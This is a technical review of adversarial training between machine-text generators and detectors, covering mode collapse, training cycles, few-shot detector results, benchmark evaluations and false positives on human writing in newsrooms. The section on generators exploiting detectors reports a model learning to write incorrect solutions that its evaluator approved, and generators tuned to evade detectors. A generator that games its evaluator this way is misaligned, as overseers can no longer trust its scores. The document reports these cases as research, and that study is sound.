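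Such measures do not guarantee balance between the two models. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) found in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* that a generator can make the detector's training fail completely.

### Mode collapse

A generator trained against a fixed detector gets the highest average reward by writing only the text that the detector scores highest. Without other restraints, training pushes the generator towards a few such texts, even though the detector would accept many others. When this happens, diversity falls while the reward holds steady or rises. The generator's outputs may overlap more, for example. Caccia and colleagues saw variety drop as soon as adversarial training began.

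One remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when a generator always writes the same text and highest when all texts are equally likely. Adding α times the entropy to the reward makes variety worth something in itself, and RADAR-2023's rewriter has a small bonus of this kind. The KL penalty, with strength β, instead charges the generator for departing from the original model. If training reached the optimum, the two methods would give these distributions:

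- with an entropy bonus, p(x) ∝ exp(R(x)/α)
- with a KL penalty, p(x) ∝ p_original(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

Suppose a detector mistakenly gives a nonsensical article a reward of 0.9 and a sensible one 0.4, and the original model would choose the nonsense once in 1,000 times. Trained on reward alone, the generator ends up writing only nonsense. With an entropy bonus and α = 0.5, it writes nonsense 73% of the time, and with a KL penalty and β = 0.5, only 0.27% of the time. The penalty works better here because it keeps the generator close to the original model, which rarely chose the nonsense, while the bonus encourages variety of any kind.

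The penalty also holds back useful changes. In Damani and colleagues' story task, training on a fixed judge's verdict alone darkened the tone, as described earlier, and left 30% of the stories overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories. The researchers tried KL penalties of different strengths. The strongest made the stories more like human ones but reduced the gain in quality. Even then, the stories were less like human ones than those from training with a detector.

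A detector that keeps learning also works against collapse. If half of the generator's stories are ominous but only a tenth of human stories are, an ideal detector using only tone would score an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Overusing the tone then lowers the generator's reward.

This doesn't protect every kind of variety. Chi and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which the teacher's outputs had several peaks and the student could represent only one. Ordinary training spread the student's probability across all the outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on a peak the student could reach. They consider this an advantage for distillation, and one good way of answering may be enough for a chat assistant, but a generator that supplies training examples for a news detector is more useful if it covers many ways of writing.

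### Cycling and forgetting

The simplest game in which training goes round in circles has the value f(x, y) = xy. One player chooses x and wants the value to be small, and the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope is y in the direction of x and x in the direction of y, so if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

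x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = 1.01 · (x² + y²). Each step therefore takes the players about 0.5% further from the equilibrium. If they start at a distance of 1, after 100 steps they are at 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64:

| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
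| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

Each step is a sensible response to the opponent's current position, but after 63 steps the players have circled the equilibrium once and are further from it than when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.01 and ten times as many of them, the final distance is 1.05. If the players take turns, as the two models in a co-training loop do, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03.

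*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) found the same behaviour in a very simple adversarial network. Near its equilibrium, the equations that govern the updates have purely imaginary eigenvalues, so they rotate the two models around the equilibrium without pulling them towards it. Simultaneous gradient steps therefore fail to converge, even with the non-saturating loss.

In the earlier example, the news generator overshot by dropping closing summaries altogether, which could start such a cycle. Once the detector starts flagging articles without a summary and loses its old rule, the generator can go back to writing summaries. A developer would see scores rise and fall repeatedly, and would see the detector do worse on saved articles from earlier rounds.

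The xy game also suggests a remedy, which is to train a model against a pool of past opponents. Over the first full turn, the players' average position is only 0.06 from the equilibrium, although no single position is closer than 1. A model that trains against past opponents responds to something like this average. For example, Olsson and colleagues' discriminators could still judge old generators after training against ten past opponents.

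A replay buffer applies the same idea with fewer resources by storing past outputs instead of past models. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* added one to Chi and colleagues' method. Half of each detector batch comes from the latest student's answers and half from the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which go back about 16 steps. The batch size stays the same, and the student still learns only from its new answers.

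The paper illustrates the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time. If the latest student gives A only 20% of the time, the ideal detector's score for A exceeds its score for B by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the batch comes instead from recent students that gave A half the time, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward still favours A, but it overreacts less to a single batch.

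In one run of 748 updates, the detector's accuracy on new answers fell below 50% six times without the buffer and once with it. The standard deviation of its accuracy over the run was 0.087 without the buffer and 0.068 with it. Since each student wrote its own answers, these figures reflect both models, not just the detector. The students' average scores over four test sets also rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and on which of three language models judged the answers.

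Old examples also make the reward slightly out of date. The paper proves that a buffer reduces the reward's expected error if it removes more variance than the square of the bias it adds. How far back a buffer should go therefore has to be tested. Damani and colleagues hedge by using two buffers in equal parts, one with recent outputs and one with a roughly uniform sample of everything since training began.

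### A generator that exploits its detector

A generator can also raise its score by finding something that the detector wrongly rewards. This shows up as a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model evaluates a generator's solutions to reasoning tasks by answering questions about each one, and its answers determine the generator's reward. The generator's accuracy rose at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to write incorrect solutions that the evaluator approved, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The closest equivalent for news would be a small share of fact-checked articles.

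*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) made such shortcuts easier to see by using a detector that receives only eight properties of a response, including its length and ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. The detector's coefficients show which properties it rewards. A frozen version rewarded responses simply for being long. Refitting the detector on recent outputs suppressed this, and the model trained with refitting won 84.2% of comparisons against the one trained with the frozen detector. Chi and colleagues' frozen detector had failed in the same way.

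Refitting the detector only partly solves the problem, because when the detector adapts to one shortcut, the generator can switch to another and later return to the first. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, for example, the stories swung between long and short.

In research on detecting machine-written text, GREATER offers the best evidence that a generator can learn to beat a detector without writing better. Its attacker became much better at evasion, but the changes it made probably left the texts less natural. A developer who looked only at the attacker's success rate would have concluded that the generator was improving.

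### Training on a few labelled examples

All of these problems are harder to control with few labelled texts. *Fight Poison with Poison* compared detectors trained on 32, 64, 128 or 256 texts from each of four datasets. Each comparison was repeated with three random draws of the training texts. All the trained detectors started from the same RoBERTa model and trained for six epochs. Each test set had 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts.

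As the comparison of RADAR-2023 with plain RoBERTa has already shown, fine-tuning with no adversary at all can beat the older adversarial methods on average accuracy. Averaging the four datasets separately for each number of examples shows where those methods fell behind, and how the paper's own system, REACT, compares:

| Labelled texts | Plain RoBERTa | RADAR-2023 | GREATER | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
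| 32 | 82.3% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| 128 | 90.2% | 85.5% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| 256 | 94.9% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Average | 88.41% | 85.35% | 87.23% | 93.60% |

GREATER is worse than plain fine-tuning only when trained on 32 texts, and with 256 it almost equals REACT. Its low average therefore reflects a failure to start learning from so few texts and is little evidence of how adversarial training performs with more data. A plausible reason for the failure is that the detector is trained on the attacker's altered texts before it has learned the basic task.

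RADAR-2023's results are more erratic. On RAID with 256 texts, its accuracy averaged 77.15%, with a standard deviation of 23.51 points between seeds. The paper doesn't list the separate runs, but the figures fit two runs at about 90.7% and one in which the detector labelled every text machine-written, which on a balanced test set gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 66.7. Three such runs would have almost exactly the reported averages and standard deviations for both measures. So probably none of the three detectors had an accuracy near 77%, and a developer who trained only once would have ended up with either a good detector or a useless one.

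REACT starts more gently, with three epochs on the original texts alone followed by three with an adversary. The adversary rewrites training texts to look human. Its rewriter's weights never change. What learns is a small model that imitates the detector's labels and helps to guide the rewriting. For a text x with a known label and its rewrite x′, the detector's loss is

L = −log p(correct label | x) − 0.5 · log p(machine | x′) + 1.2 · C

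The factor of 0.5 reduces the weight of the rewrites, which all carry the label "machine" and would otherwise dominate the training. C is a contrastive loss, which controls how similar x and x′ look to the detector. It depends on c, the cosine similarity between the detector's internal representations of the two texts, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

- if x is machine-written, C = max(0, 0.9 − c), so the pair should be close together
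- if x is human-written, C = max(0, c − 0.3), so the pair should be far apart

With a similarity of 0.8, for example, C is 0.1 for a machine text and its rewrite but 0.5 for a human text and its rewrite. This loss needs only a single pair, whereas many contrastive losses compare each text with many others, more than a small training set can supply.

The losses did not jump or diverge when the adversarial epochs began, even with 32 texts, and the contrastive loss settled early. In many runs, the adversary's loss and the detector's loss on rewrites rose and fell together, which the paper interprets as each side responding to the other. However, the adversary's loss only measures how badly the small model predicts the detector's labels, so it can rise because the detector has changed, even if the rewrites are no harder to detect.

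Removing parts of REACT gives a better idea of what helped. The attack success rates here are averages over four attacks:

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full REACT | 93.60% | 10.04% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 91.50% | 20.84% |
| With a fixed rewriting instruction | 91.42% | 23.53% |

The version with a fixed instruction is close to static training because its adversary does not adapt. But its rewriter also lacks the example texts that REACT's rewriter receives, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference. The paper reports no version without the reduced weight or the three opening epochs, so their contribution is unknown.

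REACT's steadiness also depends on the measure. Its accuracy varied less between seeds than that of plain fine-tuning, with an average standard deviation of 1.26 points against 3.15. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught more machine texts (80.81% against 73.09%), but its detection rate varied about as much, with standard deviations of 8.21 and 8.14 points. When trained on 32 texts from the OUTFOX essays, REACT caught 73.57% on average, with a standard deviation of 27.78 points. Someone who trains a detector on so few texts still can't be sure that it will be safe to use on human writers.

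### A detector that flags human writing

A detector trained on more and more polished machine text may start to flag text for being polished. The REACT experiments show a tilt towards flagging in RADAR-2023 and GREATER. On a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, F1 exceeds accuracy exactly when the detector flags more than half of all texts. RADAR-2023 and GREATER had F1 scores of 87.76 and 88.77, above their accuracies, so they were more likely to flag human texts than to miss machine texts. Plain fine-tuning leaned the other way, with an average F1 of 87.09, below its accuracy of 88.41%. This explains why it had higher accuracy than both but a lower F1.

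With only 32 texts from RAID, GREATER was heavily biased toward labeling text as machine-written. It averaged 53.91% accuracy and an F1 of 65.94, which together imply that it flagged roughly four in five human texts.

An imbalance of labels can be part of the cause. In REACT, one human text and one machine text produce two rewrites, both labelled "machine". Even with the rewrites at half weight, the machine label has twice the total weight of the human one. For a text with no clues either way, the classification loss is lowest when the detector gives "machine" a probability of 2/3, so it flags the text at the usual threshold of 0.5. At full weight, the probability would be 3/4. REACT's F1 and accuracy are nearly equal, so its detector evidently found enough clues in most texts that the imbalance mattered little.

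A developer can correct a detector's overall bias toward one label by setting its threshold on human texts. At 1% false positives, GREATER caught 76.29% of machine texts, more than plain fine-tuning, so the threshold had caused much of its error. RADAR-2023 still trailed, at 68.77%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were set on the test texts.

REACT rewrites both human and machine articles and labels all the rewrites machine-written. Its contrastive loss also pushes each human article away from its polished version. The detector therefore learns to flag a reporter's own story once a language model has polished it, though the reported tests don't measure how often this happens. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this because the detector learns it directly from the training labels. A newspaper that allows such editing would have to decide how to label those stories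 before training the detector.

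## Whether the gains hold against generators outside the loop

The teams that built co-training loops mostly tested them on text they had produced themselves. Hu and colleagues, for instance, tested each RADAR-2023 detector on text from its own source model, and the main outside system they tested against was a single rewriter. For falsehood detectors, the main outside result is still RADAR-2026's gain of 3 to 5 points on fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant. Tests of authorship detectors have been much broader, because other teams have run RADAR-2023's published detector on text from many generators it never trained with. It handles altered text well in those tests, but several detectors that never trained in a loop catch more machine text.

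### RAID: unfamiliar text at a fixed false positive rate

Dugan and colleagues built the RAID dataset because developers usually tested detectors on their own data, which made claims of 99% accuracy hard to check. They collected up to 2,000 human-written documents in each of eight domains, including BBC news, film reviews and scientific abstracts. Eleven language models then used the titles to write about 509,000 matching texts, with up to four methods of choosing words. Automatically altering texts in eleven ways brought the total to more than six million. The dataset has since grown to over 10 million documents, according to Penn Engineering. The team also keeps a public leaderboard that lists detectors trained on RAID separately.

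For the original comparison, the team took twelve detectors as their makers supplied them. A score is the percentage of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate. RADAR-2023, in the version whose source model was Vicuna, caught 70.9% and came fifth. The table compares it with four others, using six of the eleven alterations:

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Average of six alterations | Worst of six |
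|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 64.0% | 37.7% |
| RADAR-2023 | 70.9% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 61.0% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 56.7% | 72.9% | 47.7% | 21.3% |

RADAR-2023 was trained only against paraphrasing, yet its performance dropped little under any of the six alterations, so some of its robustness evidently carried over to attacks it was not trained on. But Binoculars, which had no adversarial training, performed better on unaltered text and still caught 13 points more than RADAR-2023 on paraphrased text.

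The results also depended heavily on the kind of text. RADAR-2023 caught 99.9% of the news articles by ChatGPT and GPT-4, 81% of those by GPT-2 and 66% of those by Mistral. It caught 22% of the film reviews by GPT-2 and less than 1% of those by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Dugan and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data, since detectors did best on domains and models like those they had trained on.

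Among the five detectors that were most accurate on news, RADAR-2023 had the best worst case. Dugan and colleagues found that each of the five caught 100% of the articles for some combination of generator and sampling settings. In its worst combination, RADAR-2023 still caught 40%, while the other four caught 14% or less in theirs.

None of these results isolate the effect of the loop. The closest comparison is with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which has the same base model as RADAR-2023's. OpenAI's detector caught 96% of GPT-2's texts and 34% of GPT-4's, while RADAR-2023's caught 65% and 76%. But OpenAI's was trained on text from GPT-2 alone, and RADAR-2023's on text from a newer model that follows instructions. That difference in training data, rather than the contest between detector and rewriter, could explain much of the gap.

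### What a high AUROC can hide

A false positive rate of 5% would be too high for most newsrooms, and Dugan and colleagues found that few detectors worked below 1%. The October 2026 comparison by Shill and Nandi, from which the first section took the scores of RADAR-2023 and Binoculars, provides newer standings at that stricter level. It used a sample of RAID with 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents:

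| Detector | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR-2023 | 0.874 | 24% |
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 74% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 41% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (best of three versions) | 0.828 | 69% |
| Log rank | 0.771 | 23% |
| Average log probability | 0.752 | 21% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's answers | 0.724 | 23% |

RADAR-2023 ranks first of the nine by AUROC but sixth by the share of machine text it catches. This can happen because AUROC is the area under a curve, and the only part of the curve a careful user cares about, below a 1% false positive rate, is 0.01 wide and so adds at most 0.01 to the total.

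Two hypothetical detectors show how much AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate can differ. The first gives its highest scores to 2% of human articles and ranks every machine article above the other 98%. Its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches no machine articles at a 1% false positive rate, because any threshold low enough to catch one also flags that 2% of human articles. The second ranks 74% of machine articles above every human article and the rest at random. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.74 + 0.26/2 = 0.87, but it catches about 74% of machine articles at the same false positive rate.

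Binoculars behaves much like the second of these. Its figures imply that the 26% of machine texts it misses score as more machine-like than a random human text a little less than half the time, so its scores either clearly identify a machine text or don't help distinguish it from human writing. The machine texts that RADAR-2023 misses still score as more machine-like than a random human text about 83% of the time. It gives most machine texts slightly raised scores, but enough human texts get similar scores that a strict threshold has to be set above them.

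The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Shill and Nandi set each threshold on 720 human documents, so the 1% threshold depends on the seven or so with the highest scores. But this uncertainty can't explain a gap of 50 points.

RADAR-2023 does worse on short texts. When Shill and Nandi cut the documents to 50 words and kept the threshold the same, it caught 74% of the machine texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught fewer machine texts, 32% instead of 72%, and its false positive rate stayed at 1%. Binoculars was stable at every length.

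RADAR-2023 does much better on news articles of ordinary length. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) tested it on articles that Llama 3.1, a model released after RADAR-2023, wrote from BBC headlines. RADAR-2023 caught 93% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Another trained detector, MAGE, caught 5% at that rate but 99.7% at a 5% false positive rate, so a detector's results can depend heavily on the false positive rate allowed.

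On scientific abstracts by the same model, RADAR-2023 did little better than a detector that gives every text the same label. Pedrotti and colleagues also trained Llama further to bring its style closer to human writing. The share of its news texts that RADAR-2023 caught then fell to between 32% and 62%, though RADAR-2023 was still the best of the three ready-made trained detectors in that comparison. They suggest that RADAR-2023's adversarial training may have prepared it for such shifts.

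### MAGA-Bench: rewards from a detector that hasn't seen the text

RADAR-2023's rewriter and detector always learned from the same pool of text, so each could adapt to peculiarities found only in the other. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *MAGA-Bench* that loops of this kind hardly changed their generators' output. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the detector learns what distinguishes the particular machine and human texts it trains on, and its rewards then carry little information about machine writing in general.

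Their remedy is to divide the generators, and the subjects they write about, into two groups, A and B. Each round has three steps:

1. The generators in each group write new texts.
2. Each group's detector learns to tell its own group's machine texts from human ones.
3. The generators in group A are updated with rewards from group B's detector, and the other way round.

The reward for a text x from group A is D_B(x), the probability that B's detector gives to human authorship. That detector was not trained on A's texts, so it can recognise them only by features that both groups share. The generator is therefore rewarded for removing those shared features, but not for removing quirks that only A has. Consistent with this reasoning, the method worked better the more the two groups' subjects differed.

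Song and colleagues used the trained generators to build a dataset and then tested it in two directions. They started with 72,000 English human texts in ten domains, two of them news, and had twelve models write a counterpart to each title, with the titles divided equally among the models. One version of the dataset has no special treatment. Another adds the training on detector feedback, and the full version combines it with three methods that don't train the generator. The middle column of this table shows how well twelve existing detectors cope with each version. The last column shows how well a RoBERTa detector trained on that version does on four datasets from other teams:

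| Version of the dataset | Average AUROC of twelve existing detectors | AUROC of a detector trained on it, on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 71.40% | 82.91% |
| Detector feedback only | 67.91% | 85.02% |
| All four methods | 63.27% | 87.51% |

The full version lowered the existing detectors' AUROC by 8.13 points and raised the new detector's by 4.60. Feedback alone had smaller effects, lowering the existing detectors' AUROC by 3.49 points and raising the new detector's by 2.11. Text that was harder to detect was thus also better training data, as expected from the argument about examples near the decision boundary.

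The 3.49-point fall in AUROC understates the effect of the feedback on the generators. Song and colleagues could train only the six models with public weights, so half of the machine texts are the same in the feedback and untreated versions. Because AUROC is an average over machine texts, the whole fall must come from the other half, which the trained models wrote. On those texts, the detectors lost about 7 points.

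RADAR-2023 was among the twelve. Its AUROC fell from 63.4% to 53.5%, close to guessing, so training against one rewriter had not prepared it for these generators. Even the 63.4% was weak, since it was measured on untreated text by models such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. DETree, a recent detector, scored 93.9% on the same text and lost only a point on the full version.

The gain for the new detector is also uneven. Its AUROC rose by between 3.7 and 5.4 points on all four outside datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, its average accuracy rose from 75.7% to 79.0%, but on the hardest dataset it rose only from 47.0% to 47.7%. Binoculars averaged 82.3% by the same measure without any training. The methods that did not change the generator's weights each raised the new detector's AUROC by 2.0 to 2.9 points, about as much as the feedback did, although the feedback affected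 only half of the texts.

This experiment tests the loop's text rather than its detector, because the detector that improved was a new one trained on a finished dataset. That would help a newspaper, since someone else could run the loop once and publish the dataset.

Like Binoculars, the detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training and has performed well. It compares how probable a text is under a chat model and under the same model before its chat training. On the benchmark DetectRL it averaged 91.8% over several measures, against 85.9% for a trained rival. With a different pair of models it averaged only 77.1%, so detectors of this kind also depend on a lucky choice of models. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested trained and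 untrained detectors, including RADAR-2023 and Binoculars, on unfamiliar models and subjects, and found that they did poorly at a fixed false positive rate.

### Tuning against a fixed detector, and what retraining recovers

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model trained with a fixed detector's score as its reward can learn to evade that detector and, to some extent, others.

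Retraining the detector undoes much of such an attacker's gain if the defender has examples of the attack. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that retraining a detector on known evasion methods cut their success rate to 2.5% or less, but kinds of writing far from its training data still got past it. This agrees with the GREATER results, where the range of attacks used in training mattered at least as much as training the attacker and detector in turn.

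A detector trained on the output of many rewriting tools may not need retraining to catch a new one. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper from a company that sells detectors, describes such a detector. The company tuned a new rewriter to evade it, but the detector still caught 93.2% of that rewriter's texts at its usual threshold, and all of them at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. The company has less reason than an outside team to look for a rewriter that evades the detector more often.

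The traces a generator learns to remove from its text also depend on what the detector it is trained against measures. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested models tuned against Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but a detector based on writing style still scored 0.96. The style detector had 100 examples of the original model's writing. A third detector with the same examples compared meaning instead of style and scored 0.66, so the examples alone don't explain the result. Rivera Soto and colleagues also showed that an attacker can defeat the style detector on a single document, but detection recovered as they pooled more documents, as expected from the mathematics of many articles from one source.

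### Detectors on the models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used older or smaller generators than the ones people now write with. Epoch AI, a research group that doesn't sell detectors, tested three commercial ones in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human side consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The models first wrote a new piece in imitation of each author, then a second piece on the same subject from a short, plain request:

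| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain machine passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Ordinary prose from more capable models is evidently still detectable. For plain passages of this length, the gap between the best detectors' true and false positive rates is close to 1, so the theoretical ceiling doesn't yet limit them. Even for the imitations, the gap is about 0.9.

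The three detectors did worse on scientific writing than their averages suggest, missing between 24% and 29% of imitations. Sixteen of Originality's nineteen false positives were fiction. The test contained no news. A true error rate of up to about 0.6% could plausibly produce zero errors in 495 passages if the passages were independent, but they are not fully independent because each author supplied five.

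Non-native English writers are at greater risk from detectors than these figures suggest. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged as machine-written more than 60% of essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Dugan and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this bias and oppose any use of detectors to discipline people. Epoch AI's test can't show whether newer products have solved the problem, because it used texts by established writers and doesn't separate them by native language.

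Translation software creates a related risk. Shill and Nandi found that RADAR-2023 flagged 37% of human documents that had been machine-translated into another language and back, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A reporter who drafts in Spanish and machine-translates the story could face a similar risk, though nobody has measured that case here.

### Machine-written articles in American newspapers

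Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated how much machine-written text a detector would meet in American newspapers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as machine-written and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing, 9.1% in all.

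The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest share of any subject, and reports on war and crime had among the lowest. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, 4.5% of opinion pieces were flagged, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guest writers.

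Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also found invented claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled fully machine-written. Machine authorship was therefore a warning sign for errors in this sample, but it did not prove an article false, since they found no invented claims in most of these articles.

The audit depends on the accuracy of its detector, Pangram, and some of the audit's authors work for the company that makes it. The company reports a false positive rate of 0.001% on news. Russell and colleagues also cite an outside evaluation that found 0.08%, at which about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be mistakes. They also ran a competing detector, GPTZero, on 500 flagged and 500 unflagged articles. It agreed with Pangram on 78.4% of the flagged articles and 98.4% of the others. Extrapolated to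 the whole collection, GPTZero's results would put the flagged share at about 8.6%, so the choice of detector barely changes the estimated share, although the two disagree about many individual articles.

### How many of the flags are right

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 articles, of which 900 are machine-written, close to the share in the audit. It catches 90% of those, or 810. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 91 of the 9,100 human articles, so 810 of its 901 flags, or 90%, are right. At a false positive rate of 9%, it flags 819 human articles, and only half of its flags are right. If π is the share of machine-written articles, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

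share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The same formula shows what changes when the newspaper or the detector does:

| Machine-written articles in 10,000 | False positive rate | Machine articles caught | Human articles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.08% | 810 | 7 | 99% |
| 900 | 1% | 810 | 91 | 90% |
| 900 | 9% | 810 | 819 | 50% |
| 170 | 1% | 153 | 98 | 61% |

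The last row uses the 1.7% rate that Russell and colleagues found at large newspapers. The detector performs as well there, but fewer articles are machine-written, so a larger share of the articles it flags are human-written. An editor at a large paper therefore needs a stricter threshold than one at a small paper to be equally sure that a flag is correct.

A low detection rate also reduces the share of flags that are correct. RADAR-2023 caught 24% in Shill and Nandi's comparison. At that rate, it would correctly flag 216 of 900 machine-written articles, and with the 91 wrong flags included, 70% of all flags would be correct. At Binoculars' rate of 74%, 88% would be correct.

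These calculations also assume that the false positive rate measured on one collection applies to the articles being checked. If the 10,000 items were 50-word news briefs and RADAR-2023 used the threshold that Shill and Nandi had set on longer documents, it would flag 666 machine-written briefs and about 5,550 human-written ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.
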